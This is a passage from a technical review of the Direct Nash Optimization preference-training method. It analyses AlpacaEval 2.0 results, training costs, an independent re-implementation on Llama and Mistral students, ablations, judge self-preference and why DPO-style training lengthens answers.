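|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 6.99% | 34.38% | 27.39 |
| LC win rate | 10.76% | 33.05% | 22.29 |
| As in the abstract (raw to LC) | 6.99% | 33.05% | 26.06 |

The caption of the paper's results table gives both like-for-like gains, raw and length-controlled. The gain stated in the abstract is slightly smaller than the raw gain and 3.8 points larger than the length-controlled gain.

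The gain in length-controlled win rate shrinks to about 17 points when measured from the fully fine-tuned Orca-2.5 instead of its first epoch. This is still a large improvement for a 7-billion-parameter model. But the student still performed worse than its teacher on this test, since a 33% win rate means the judge preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answer about two times in three.

### More prompts or more iterations

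Rosset and colleagues present the run under the heading "DNO Scales with More Data". Comparing the two runs at the same iteration suggests that the additional iterations mattered more than the additional prompts:

| After | Smaller run: prompts used | Smaller run: raw win rate | Larger run: prompts used | Larger run: raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 iteration | 20,000 | about 10% | 100,000 | 10.67% |
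| 2 iterations | 40,000 | about 21% | 200,000 | 16.94% |
| 3 iterations | 60,000 | 24.97% | 300,000 | 26.74% |

The larger run used five times as many prompts per iteration as the smaller run. It was behind after two iterations and roughly level after three, when its LC win rate was 0.8 points lower. Its whole advantage came from iterations 4 to 6.

This fits Rosset and colleagues' suspicion that the "depth" of iterations matters more than the "width", the number of samples in each. They also suspect that splitting the data into equal parts may not be best, but they did not test either idea thoroughly. Depth may matter more because, in the theory, adding pairs makes an update more accurate but only a new iteration changes its target.

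The two runs are hard to compare because they used different mixtures of prompts. UltraFeedback's prompts may resemble AlpacaEval's instructions more closely than mathematics questions do, which would have helped the smaller run. The later iterations also added both new prompts and new samples. Six iterations with only 10,000 prompts each would separate these two effects and take far less compute.

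### About a quarter of a million dollars

An appendix to the paper itemizes the cost of one iteration:

| Step | Resources | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling five answers to each prompt | 18–24 hours on 80 A100 GPUs | about $6,000 |
| Grading with GPT-4 | about 450 million prompt tokens and 60 million completion tokens | about $34,000 |
| Training | 12–24 hours on 16 A100 GPUs | not stated |

The sampling cost implies a rate of $3 to $4 per GPU-hour. At that rate, training would cost between $600 and $1,600. One iteration would cost about $41,000 and all six about $245,000. Grading accounts for more than four fifths of that. Rosset and colleagues call it ironic that training was the cheapest step.

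Annotating each prompt used about 4,500 input tokens and 600 output tokens, and cost 34 cents. Comparing the answers in pairs would have required sending each answer five times instead of once. Most of the output tokens were probably written justifications, since the scores take very few tokens.

The total excludes the gold responses, hyperparameter searches and any failed attempts. If GPT-4 Turbo's gold responses to the 600,000 training prompts were about as long as its answers on AlpacaEval, they would come to roughly 300 million completion tokens, close to the 360 million that the annotator generated over all six iterations.

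Failures can be expensive in a sequential method. Each iteration trains on answers from the previous policy, so a grading error changes the student and, through it, the next batch of answers. Rosset and colleagues say the only remedy is to "roll back" to the iteration that introduced the error. If a developer noticed after iteration 6 that something had gone wrong in iteration 3, they would have to repeat four iterations, at a cost of about $164,000. This is a practical argument for running fewer iterations, even if more would produce better scores.

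Sampling and training took 30 to 48 hours per iteration, or about 8 to 12 days for the whole run, not including grading. Rosset and colleagues suggest saving time by grading answers as soon as they are ready instead of waiting for the whole batch.

### How 33% compared with other models in 2024

The paper describes the result as the state of the art for a 7-billion-parameter model, and the first at that size to exceed 30% on both win rates. It also says that the student outperformed Mistral Large, older versions of GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Self-Rewarding model. The leaderboard figures that Dubois and colleagues published at about the same time allow a closer comparison:

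| Model | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 40.4% | 29.0% | 1,388 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 36.6% | 26.5% | 1,549 |
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 35.3% | 22.1% | 1,371 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34.9% | 25.6% | 1,420 |
| DNO, iteration 6 | 33.1% | 34.4% | 2,683 |
| Mistral Large | 32.7% | 21.4% | 1,362 |
| GPT-4 (version 0613) | 30.2% | 15.8% | 1,140 |
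| Self-Rewarding 70B | – | 20.4% | 2,552 |

DNO has the highest raw win rate in the table. After the length adjustment, it is level with Mistral Large, about three points ahead of one older version of GPT-4 and about two points behind another. The claim that DNO outperforms "older versions of GPT-4" therefore depends on the version and the measure. The comparison with the Self-Rewarding model uses only raw win rates.

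### AlpacaEval 2.0 since then

Other small models soon passed 33%. Tsai and colleagues cite an LC win rate of 44.7% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with SimPO, and 42.6% for a different Llama 3 model trained with INPO and without a proprietary model. A better starting model explains much of this. In runs by Nan and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at about 30%, close to where Orca-2.5 finished after six iterations of DNO. So the later scores do not show that SimPO or INPO is a better method.

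Tsai and colleagues also note that the SimPO-trained model scored above Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had 34.4%. They say that a small model beating a much larger model from the same family on this benchmark is not in itself evidence of a better algorithm. The benchmark is also less credible because a fixed, specially crafted response can score far higher than any of these models.

In their documentation, AlpacaEval's maintainers recommend the benchmark as a quick, cheap substitute for human evaluation during development. They warn against using it to decide whether to release a model, because its instructions may not represent advanced use and automatic judges may favour style over factual accuracy.

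The original judge, the GPT-4 Turbo version gpt-4-1106-preview, is now unavailable through OpenAI's standard service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists two shutdown dates for it, March 26 and October 23, 2026. Both have passed, and by November the model was no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns. In July 2026, it was still listed as the default judge in the documentation for EvalScope, a tool for running benchmarks.

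The opponent's answers are stored, so a developer can still compare a new model with them. But the verdicts must now come from another judge, so new scores are not comparable with the old ones. The re-implementation by Tsai and colleagues will soon have the same problem, because it used GPT-4o as judge and OpenAI plans to shut down the remaining 2024 versions of GPT-4o on January 14, 2027.

### Later use of DNO

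No developer appears to have stated publicly that it used DNO to train a released model. In the September 2024 talk, Rosset presented the method as research and named no product that used it. Tsai and colleagues, whose study was published in November 2026, found no public implementation of practical DNO and no earlier independent re-implementation. Developers often don't disclose their training methods, and practical DNO is so close to iterative DPO that a company could use most of the recipe and call it iterative DPO.

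## An independent re-implementation on Llama and Mistral models

Microsoft's experiments all used Orca-2.5 as the student and GPT-4 Turbo as the annotator, so they did not show whether DNO would work with other models. Tsai and colleagues rebuilt practical DNO from the paper's description and tried it on two other students. They ran the experiments between July and December 2024 at Synopsys, a chip-design software company, and published them in November 2026 without repeating any on newer models.

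### Two students and GPT-4o in every other role

The student models were Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, both already tuned to follow instructions. In the main runs, GPT-4o wrote the gold responses, graded the answers and judged the finished models on AlpacaEval 2.0. Their opponents there were GPT-4o itself and GPT-4-0613, an older version of GPT-4.

The re-implementation used the schedule from Microsoft's three-iteration run on UltraFeedback. Its only change to the pair rule was that one student answer had to outscore another by two points instead of one.

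Tsai and colleagues trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the network's weights fixed and trains small added matrices called adapters. After each iteration, they merged the adapters into the model. Switching off the new adapters then recovers $\pi_t$, so the reference policy doesn't need a second copy in memory. But LoRA can represent fewer policies than full training, which makes the theory's realizability assumption harder to meet.

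They tried two learning rates in the first iteration of each experiment and kept the better one. For most DNO runs this was $5 \times 10^{-6}$, a tenth of Microsoft's usual rate. The choice of rate changed the win rate against GPT-4-0613 by 5 to 10 points, which is as large as many of the effects they set out to measure. They acknowledge that the scores are optimistic if they picked the rate on the same benchmark.

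They trained each configuration only once. The standard error of a raw win rate is at most 1.9 points, so the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2.5 points from the evaluation alone. Training adds more variation. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), the GSM8K scores of five DPO runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, differing only in random seed, had a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

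Unlike Microsoft, Tsai and colleagues checked whether test questions appeared in the training data. They found 13 of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions word for word in UltraFeedback, too few to explain much of any gain, though they did not search for near-duplicates.

### Gains in every iteration

These are the win rates against GPT-4o, with average answer length in characters:

| Model | Llama: LC | Llama: raw | Llama: length | Mistral: LC | Mistral: raw | Mistral: length |
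|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.71% | 35.51% | 2,237 | 6.77% | 5.47% | 1,375 |
| DNO, iteration 1 | 39.01% | 43.04% | 3,281 | 9.94% | 10.64% | 2,424 |
| DNO, iteration 2 | 41.57% | 44.66% | 3,626 | 13.62% | 13.45% | 5,365 |
| DNO, iteration 3 | 45.32% | 48.26% | 3,786 | 18.44% | 18.53% | 7,506 |
| Offline DPO, 3 epochs | 37.02% | 37.58% | 2,173 | 7.05% | 5.85% | 1,465 |
| Supervised training, 3 epochs | 33.73% | 35.47% | 2,417 | 5.37% | 4.98% | 1,804 |

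Both students improved on both measures in every iteration. Llama gained 13.6 LC points and Mistral 11.7, so DNO's gains do not depend on Orca-2.5. More than half of Llama's LC gain came in the first iteration, whereas Mistral's gains grew from one iteration to the next. After three iterations, Llama won 388 of its 805 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one.

Against GPT-4-0613, Llama's length-controlled win rate rose from 49.64% to 70.18% and Mistral's from 18.40% to 38.20%. Mistral stopped improving against this opponent after the second iteration, and its raw win rate then fell from 40.17% to 37.85%. This could be saturation or noise, since there was only one run.

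DNO's lead over offline DPO, 8.3 LC points for Llama and 11.4 for Mistral, is harder to interpret because it combines the effect of sampling from the student with that of a newer teacher. The offline pairs came from UltraFeedback's existing answers, which models from 2023 had written. DNO's pairs included new answers and grades from GPT-4o, which was also the judge. The supervised baseline used the same old answers, and ten epochs of training on them reduced Llama's LC win rate to 24.01%, probably because many were worse than what Llama could already write.

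The grades during training followed the same pattern as in Microsoft's run. GPT-4o gave Llama's first batch of answers an average of 3.28 and its own gold responses 4.86. By the third batch, Llama was 0.26 points ahead. Mistral never caught up, and its last batch averaged 4.13 against 4.66 for the gold responses. Like Microsoft's student, the Llama model that wrote the third batch led on the rubric but not on the benchmark, where it won 44.7% of its comparisons with GPT-4o.

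### Level with a model nine times its size

Tsai and colleagues also evaluated a larger model from each student's family the same way. Against GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct had an LC win rate of 41.40% and a raw win rate of 39.94%. The trained 8B student's LC win rate was 3.9 points higher, and its raw win rate was 8.3 points higher. The 8.3-point lead is about 3.4 standard errors, so evaluation noise is unlikely to explain it. The student also scored higher than the 70B model on both measures against GPT-4-0613.

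This is much weaker than saying that the 8B model is better. The two models were never compared directly, and when preferences can be cyclic, a model that does better against a shared opponent can still lose a direct comparison. Unlike the 70B model, the 8B model had also trained on the judge's answers and grades. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4-0613 as the opponent does not remove this advantage, because the judge is still GPT-4o.

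The size of the lead is also uncertain. In a second run of the full DNO procedure, the reference for Tsai and colleagues' ablations, the 8B model's raw win rate was 41.77%, only 1.8 points above the 70B model's.

Methods other than DNO have done this too. Like SimPO, SPPO raised the earlier Llama 3 8B model above the 70B version, with an LC win rate of 38.8% in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024).

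Mistral still scored below the larger Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. Its raw win rate against GPT-4o was almost the same as Mixtral's (18.53% versus 18.76%), but its LC win rate was 4.7 points lower.

### Open-weight annotators

Grading with GPT-4 was by far the largest cost of Microsoft's big run, and commercial providers can withdraw their models. Tsai and colleagues therefore repeated the training with annotators whose weights are public. They used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct for the Llama student and Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters) for the Mistral student, and kept GPT-4o as the judge.

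| Student | Annotator | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Share of LC gain kept | Share of raw gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT-4o | 45.32% | 48.26% | – | – |
| Llama | Llama 3.1 70B | 40.13% | 47.45% | 62% | 94% |
| Mistral | GPT-4o | 18.44% | 18.53% | – | – |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 | 16.30% | 17.81% | 82% | 94% |

Most of the improvement does not require a proprietary annotator. Changing the annotator made almost no difference to either student's raw win rate. Against GPT-4-0613, the Llama student kept only 45% of its LC gain, while the Mistral student did slightly better than with GPT-4o's grades (38.71% versus 38.20%). Llama's larger LC loss could mean that GPT-4o grades more accurately, or that it favors answers from a model trained on GPT-4o's grades.

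However, Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the gold responses in these runs. If it was GPT-4o, the student models still learned from a proprietary model's answers. They therefore limit their claim to the grading step.

The Mistral run also shows no progress after the first iteration. Its LC win rate was 16.40%, then 14.29%, then 16.30%. Mistral Large 2 was the least consistent annotator in how it formatted its scores, but nobody counted the unusable replies, so their effect is unknown. (The published average answer length after iteration 2 is 5,365 characters in both Mistral runs, which may be a copying error.)

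### Removing one component at a time

For the ablations, Tsai and colleagues trained Llama with parts of the procedure removed or changed, in a configuration separate from the main runs. The run without look-back started from a supervised checkpoint, so its proper comparison is a full run from that checkpoint. All figures are for iteration 3 against GPT-4o, and each change is relative to the matching full run:

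| Variant | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Change in LC | Change in raw | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.90% | 41.77% | – | – | 5,324 |
| No gold responses | 36.97% | 40.91% | −6.93 | −0.86 | 2,648 |
| Teacher always preferred (SPIN's rule) | 35.17% | 41.99% | −8.73 | +0.22 | 3,207 |
| Only teacher-preferred pairs (DNO-Restrictive) | 37.98% | 38.62% | −5.92 | −3.15 | 4,802 |
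| Full procedure from the supervised checkpoint | 44.92% | 45.14% | – | – | 4,342 |
| No look-back, from the supervised checkpoint | 35.00% | 41.61% | −9.92 | −3.53 | 2,489 |

Every change lowers the LC win rate by 6 to 10 points. Removing the gold responses or always preferring the teacher makes practically no difference to the raw win rate, and the other two changes lower it by 3 to 4 points, less than one and a half standard errors. Against GPT-4-0613, removing the gold responses lowers the LC win rate by 14.1 points but raises the raw win rate by 1.9. Most of the evidence that these components matter therefore comes from the length adjustment. Tsai and colleagues note this for the pair rules and say they have not validated the adjustment for answers as long as those the full procedure produces.

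Look-back has the best support, since removing it lowered all four scores (both win rates against both opponents). But removing it also shortens training. In the main Llama run, the third iteration had only about 21,000 new pairs, and look-back could add as many as 23,000 old ones. If the ablation had similar numbers, removing look-back cut the last iteration's training data by about half. No run replaced the old pairs with an equal number of new ones to control for this.

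### Why the two win rates disagree

The length adjustment raises the full procedure's score by 2.1 points, though its answers average 5,324 characters, and lowers the score of the variant without look-back by 6.6 points, though its answers are less than half as long. This is nearly the opposite of what we might expect, which is that the models with the longest answers would lose points.

The reason is the length term in the regression used to compute the LC win rate. Dubois and colleagues write this term as $\phi \tanh(d/s)$, where $d$ is the difference in length between the model's answer and the opponent's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of $d$.

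The coefficient $\phi$ is fitted separately for each model, so the length adjustment depends on where a model wins as well as how much it writes. For a model that usually writes more than its opponent, removing the length term lowers the score if the model tends to win where its answers are especially long (positive $\phi$) and raises it if the model tends to win where they are relatively short (negative $\phi$).

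Scores against GPT-4-0613 give an extreme example. The untrained Llama model and the one trained with offline DPO wrote answers of nearly equal average length, 2,237 and 2,173 characters. The adjustment lowered the untrained model's win rate from 62.19% to 49.64% and raised the DPO model's from 54.12% to 66.40%. The DPO model therefore scored 8.1 points below the untrained model before the adjustment and 16.8 points above it afterward.

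A few very long answers could have this effect on the full procedure. In the main Llama run, about 5% of answers reached or nearly reached the 4,096-token limit, which helped raise the average length to 3,786 characters, compared with a median of 2,796. If such answers usually lose, they lower $\phi$. Setting the length difference to zero then raises the estimated win rate, as if the model had never written them. The published results do not include the fitted coefficients, so this explanation is untested.

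Other papers give further reasons for caution about the LC win rate. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that if a model always writes more than its opponent, there are no data on how it would do at equal length, and the LC estimate can be badly wrong. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's LC win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was asked for. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared the raw and LC win rates with human choices for three sets of GPT-4 answers, and the raw win rate was closer each time. For the concise answers, the human win rate was 10.8%, the raw win rate 16.0% and the LC win rate 35.2%. This is partly expected, because people judged the answers as written, while the LC win rate estimates a comparison at equal length.

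Six Llama runs with the usual two-point margin, including those with different numbers of samples, had LC scores between 43.9% and 46.0%, while all four reduced variants scored between 35.0% and 38.0%. But the margin sweep used separate code, and its run with the same two-point margin scored only 37.72%, a gap about as large as the effect of removing a component. The raw win rate for the full procedure also varied. It was 48.26% in the main run and 41.77% in the ablation reference.

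### From one to seven samples per prompt

Varying the number of student answers per prompt had little effect on the LC win rate:

| Student answers per prompt | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Selected pairs | Pairs of two student answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.90% | 39.68% | 6,733 | 0 |
| 3 | 45.96% | 41.37% | 28,346 | 7,793 |
| 5 | 43.90% | 41.77% | 68,524 | 33,379 |
| 7 | 44.15% | 38.75% | 68,819 | 45,614 |

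The one-sample run is the most informative about DNO's theory. DNO's reward is the win rate against the current policy, and estimating it requires comparing student answers to the same prompt. This run had only one student answer per prompt, so every pair compared it with GPT-4o's answer, and the data contained no estimate of the reward. Yet the run did as well in LC win rate as the five-sample run, with a tenth of the pairs.

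In the run without gold responses, by contrast, every pair compares two student answers, which is closest to the self-play that the theory describes. Its LC win rate is 7.9 points lower than the one-sample run's, but its raw win rate is 1.2 points higher. If the LC figures are right, most of the benefit came from comparisons with the teacher and self-play added little, but if the raw figures are the better guide, self-play alone did just as well. The full procedure, which combines the two, did not clearly beat the better of them on either measure.

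Using one sample also makes each iteration much less work, since the student writes a fifth as much text and the annotator grades two answers instead of six. Tsai and colleagues still used five samples in their main runs, following Rosset and colleagues.

### Supervised training first

Developers usually fine-tune a model on good answers before they train it on preferences. Tsai and colleagues tested this approach by running DNO from their supervised checkpoints instead of the original instruct models.

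For Llama, adding the supervised stage before DNO made little difference. The LC win rate against GPT-4o was 44.92%, compared with 43.90% for direct DNO in the same configuration and 45.32% in the main run. For Mistral, the extra stage reduced the win rate from 18.44% to 12.58%. This may be because the supervised stage had already lowered Mistral's score before DNO began, but the re-implementation did not include a run from a different supervised checkpoint. The two-stage Mistral model's answers averaged only 2,030 characters, compared with 7,506 for direct DNO. Both students were already instruction-tuned, so these results do not show whether a purely pre-trained model would need the supervised stage.

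### Cost

A run of three iterations made about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, half for gold responses and half for grading, and took 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs. In each iteration, generating the student's answers took three to four hours, grading took about two hours with many requests in parallel, and training took six to eight hours.

Writing answers and training therefore used about 110 to 145 GPU-hours, or roughly $320 to $580 at the $3 to $4 per GPU-hour implied by Microsoft's figures. Tsai and colleagues do not give a price for the API calls. Microsoft's large run used about 25 times as many GPU-hours per prompt to sample five answers. Part of the difference may be because Tsai and colleagues used vLLM, a fast text-generation program. A small team can afford DNO at this scale, especially with an open-weight annotator.

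### Failed baselines and missing controls

Tsai and colleagues also trained Llama with SPPO and online DPO. The resulting LC win rates were 31.28% with SPPO and 29.92% with online DPO, slightly below the untrained model's 31.71%. The researchers draw no conclusion about either method because they tuned only the learning rate.

SPPO works under other conditions. *S-SPPO* (2026) evaluated the released SPPO models with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and found that three iterations had raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 28.31% to 44.79%. But SPPO can be unstable. Its training loss diverged in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, although the resulting model still scored 2.8 points higher than DPO's on GSM8K.

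The list of controls that Tsai and colleagues say are missing is long:

- a judge from outside the GPT family, a second benchmark and human raters;
- repeated training runs, and paired comparisons of models on the same prompts;
- win rates for answers of matched length;
- tests of other abilities, which could reveal losses like the drop on GSM8K in Microsoft's run;
- a run without any margin filter, and a sweep of $\beta$ at a fixed margin;
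- supervised training on the teacher's own answers;
- offline DPO on the pairs from DNO's first iteration, with the same amount of training.

The last two would be the most useful for explaining the gains. Tsai and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that supervised training on GPT-4's answers outperformed the AI-feedback pipelines they studied. If that were true here, a developer could skip the grading. If offline DPO on the first iteration's pairs matched three full iterations, the repeated sampling that distinguishes DNO from ordinary DPO would be unnecessary.

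## What the runs share: the teacher as judge, and longer answers

In each of the four main DNO runs, a single model wrote the gold responses, graded the training answers, judged the benchmark and supplied the opposing answers. The student's length-controlled win rate rose in all four, and so did the length of its answers:

| Student | Teacher, annotator, judge and opponent | Prompts | Iterations | LC win rate, start → end | Average length in characters, start → end |
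|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca-2.5, smaller run | GPT-4 Turbo | 60,000 | 3 | 10.76% → 22.59% | 1,174 → 2,228 |
| Orca-2.5, larger run | GPT-4 Turbo | 600,000 | 6 | 10.76% → 33.05% | 1,174 → 2,683 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GPT-4o | 64,000 | 3 | 31.71% → 45.32% | 2,237 → 3,786 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | GPT-4o | 64,000 | 3 | 6.77% → 18.44% | 1,375 → 7,506 |

The student may have improved by correcting its own mistakes, which is the purpose of on-policy training. It may also have learned from a stronger model's answers, picked up a style that the judge scores highly, or written longer answers. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and testing each one requires a different control.

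### Fresh samples without a teacher

When Microsoft compared DNO with offline DPO, the grading rubric and the teacher's answers changed along with the sampling. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, ran a cleaner comparison at Meta. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as the re-implementation did, and used 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations. A small open-weight reward model scored the student's answers, and DPO trained on the best and worst answer to each prompt. No stronger model wrote any answers, and no GPT model graded them. The DPO runs differed mainly in how often the program that generates answers received the student's latest weights:

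| Weights refreshed | LC win rate, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | LC win rate, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training (starting model) | 27.3% | 21.3% |
| Never (offline DPO) | 53.2% | 38.3% |
| Every 10 updates | 81.6% | 59.4% |
| Every 5 updates | 78.7% | 60.7% |
| Every update | 83.1% | 60.1% |

So fresh samples can produce large gains without a teacher's answers or the judge's grades. This is the best evidence that on-policy correction could explain part of DNO's improvement.

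The result from Lanchantin and colleagues is weaker evidence for DNO's own schedule. Refreshing every 10 updates gives about 150 refreshes over a 1,500-step run. At Microsoft's batch size of 64, each iteration of the smaller DNO run took roughly 950 to 1,900 updates, all on answers sampled before the first update. Lanchantin and colleagues distinguish their schedule from iterative DPO, which refreshes much less often. They also found that a 100-update interval was too unstable for chat training, although it worked as well as fully online training on mathematics problems.

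Their runs also show that a high LC win rate can be a poor guide to other abilities. After online training on chat prompts alone, the student's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. With GPT-4o as judge, the same student had an LC win rate of 62.8%, against 43.5% for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which solved 67.2% of the MATH500 problems. Tsai and colleagues also found that their 8B student outscored the 70B model on AlpacaEval, but they ran no mathematics test. Lanchantin and colleagues avoided the loss by mixing in mathematics problems with checkable answers. With that mix, MATH500 accuracy rose to 57.3% and the LC win rate to 65.6%.

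The main evidence in the DNO runs that on-policy correction helps is that Microsoft's student model did worse when it trained on all the pairs in one shuffled pass. The runs lack a control that Tsai and colleagues describe, in which offline DPO trains on the first iteration's pairs for the same amount of training. This control would keep the teacher, annotator and rubric the same, so any remaining lead for DNO would come from resampling.

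### Supervised training on the teacher's answers

If the student is mainly learning to write like GPT-4, a developer could train it on GPT-4's answers directly. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, compared this approach with AI feedback on several pre-trained models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. For the feedback approach, they first trained the student on a teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the rest, a critic model compared one answer from the teacher with one from the student, and they trained the student on these comparisons with a single round of DPO. For the direct approach, they used supervised training on one model's answers to all the prompts.

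With GPT-3.5 as teacher and GPT-4 as critic, feedback usually added more than 10 points to the win rate. But supervised training on GPT-4's own answers did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, feedback added little or nothing. The results with Claude were similar. Sharma and colleagues conclude that feedback mostly made up for a weak teacher.

DNO's main runs use the same model as teacher and annotator, the setting in which feedback helped least. But Microsoft also ran something close to the supervised control, and the result suggests that feedback did help here. Four epochs of training on preferred answers, all from GPT-4 Turbo, raised Orca-2.5's LC win rate by only 0.9 points, while DNO raised it by 11.8.

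Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results. Sharma and colleagues started from pre-trained models, whereas Orca-2.5 had already had supervised training and may have had less to gain from more of it. Microsoft's supervised run also used a tenth of the learning rate of most of its other experiments. Its student still wrote only 1,420 characters per answer on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo averages 2,049, so it may not have learned to imitate the teacher closely. Sharma and colleagues also used the original AlpacaEval, which has a much weaker opponent and no length adjustment.

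They also explain when feedback should beat imitation. In a simulated choice among 100 actions, they placed a teacher's choices around the 80th percentile of quality and a student's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher gave better results than learning from comparisons between the student's choices, because the student almost never tried a good action. Feedback could win if the student's samples included actions better than the teacher's. By DNO's own grades, this was often true in the last iteration of the smaller run, when Microsoft's student beat the teacher in most of the new pairs, and imitation has no way to use pairs that the student wins.

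One of their experiments also bears on sampling. When they trained Mistral 7B on preferences between answers that involved Llama 7B's samples instead of its own, its win rate was 68.5% instead of 71.1%. For Llama 7B, the swap raised the win rate from 45.0% to 47.6%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the source of the samples made little difference. However, the experiment used a single round of training, so it does not test whether a student benefits from new samples after it has changed.

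Nobody has run the supervised control for the Llama and Mistral students. Tsai and colleagues already had GPT-4o's answers to all 64,000 prompts, so the control would have required further calls to GPT-4o only to judge the result. If supervised training fell well short of DNO, the teacher's answers alone could not explain the gain, but the teacher's grades still could.

### How much a judge favours its own students

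A student trained by GPT-4o may score well with it as a judge because the student has acquired its habits. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, then training a separate copy of a pre-trained student on each set of answers. Each teacher then judged the students against one another. All the judges should favour a student that is simply better, so if each favours its own student, the difference comes from the relationship between judge and student rather than from quality.

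Their preference leakage score expresses this as a relative difference. Suppose a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does. The average is 50%, and 60% is 20% above that, so the student's score is 20%. The published score averages this over the two students in a pair. Because the score is relative to the average win rate, it equals the gap between the two judges in percentage points only when the average win rate is 50%.

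For students based on Mistral 7B, with GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, the scores averaged over AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard (a benchmark of 500 harder questions) were:

| Judge's relation to the teacher | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Same series (for example, GPT-4 Turbo judging GPT-4o's student) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series (GPT-3.5 Turbo judging GPT-4o's student) | 2.8% |

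All the main DNO runs belong in the first row, but 23.6% is probably too high for them because it comes from supervised training. When the teachers only labelled pairs for one round of DPO, the score was 5.2%, or 2.7% on AlpacaEval alone. DNO lies somewhere between the two cases because it uses the DPO loss, but for several rounds and with the teacher's own answers among the candidates. In the GPT-4o runs, GPT-4o wrote the preferred answer in 23% to 67% of an iteration's selected pairs.

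At an average win rate of 45%, a score of 2.7% means the two judges differ by about 2.4 points. A score of 18.4%, the figure for supervised training on AlpacaEval, means they differ by about 17 points, which is more than the Llama student's whole LC gain of 13.6 points. But these scores cannot be subtracted from DNO's results, because the DNO student's opponent was GPT-4o itself, which presumably benefits at least as much from the judge's preferences.

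The leakage seems to come from surface features. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers while preserving their content, and the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style and to 9.8% without the original formatting. When asked, the judges could not reliably pick out their own students' answers. The answers did carry detectable traces of the teacher's habits, since a small trained classifier identified the right student 82% of the time.

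The score was close to zero with GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B as the two teachers (−0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with Qwen students), which complicates the evidence from open-weight annotators. The score measures disagreement between two judges, so it would be zero if both were impartial, but also if both favored the same style. Tsai and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 70B as annotator, and the student kept 94% of its raw gain. If the two models have similar preferences, a student trained on one model's judgments would score well with the other as judge, and the 94% would be weak evidence of quality.

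A judge from another family would be more informative. Dubois and colleagues re-judged several models' answers this way. GPT-4-0613's LC win rate was 30.2% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and 20.5% with Claude 3 Opus. Mistral Large's was 32.7% and 28.2% with those judges and 45.5% when it judged itself, although its scores were generous for every model. The five models they compared ranked in the same order under all three judges. A DNO student could therefore lose many points under a new judge and still rank above the model it started from.

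The re-implementation already covers half of the experiment that Li and colleagues designed. One Llama student was trained on GPT-4o's grades and another on Llama 3.1 70B's, but only GPT-4o judged their answers. Having Llama 3.1 70B and a model from a third family judge the same answers would require no new training and would show how much of the 5.2-point LC difference between the students comes from the judge.

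### Why the answers get longer

The students were not simply copying the length of the teacher's answers. On the training prompts, Mistral's answers averaged 806 characters before the first iteration and 2,951 before the third, while GPT-4o's went from 1,148 to 1,446. Answers also grew with open-weight annotators, ending at 3,185 characters for the Llama student and 7,699 for the Mistral student.

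DPO often makes answers longer. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two datasets of human preferences. The preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogue data and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries, but the trained models wrote answers about twice as long. Smaller values of $\beta$ produced longer answers, and Microsoft used the two smallest values in that study, 0.05 and 0.1, for DNO. DNO also replaces the reference policy in every iteration, so nothing in the loss keeps the student's answers near their original length.

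The loss may be part of the reason answers get longer. Log-ratios add up over tokens, so when the preferred answer is long, the model can widen the gap between it and the rejected answer with a smaller change per token.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, give a different derivation. They show that the loss is more sensitive to the probability of the less likely answer, which is usually the longer one. This is correct for probabilities, but the loss has equal and opposite slopes in the two log-probabilities, regardless of length. Since a network's gradient can be written in terms of log-probabilities, their argument alone does not establish a bias toward length. Their remedy, which gives less weight to the longer answer's extra tokens, still made answers 10% to 40% shorter than DPO's while improving benchmark scores. *Eliminating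 Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) instead samples an equal number of tokens from both answers, and also reports less verbosity and better scores. *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025), however, says that existing remedies either fail to control length well or make the model worse.

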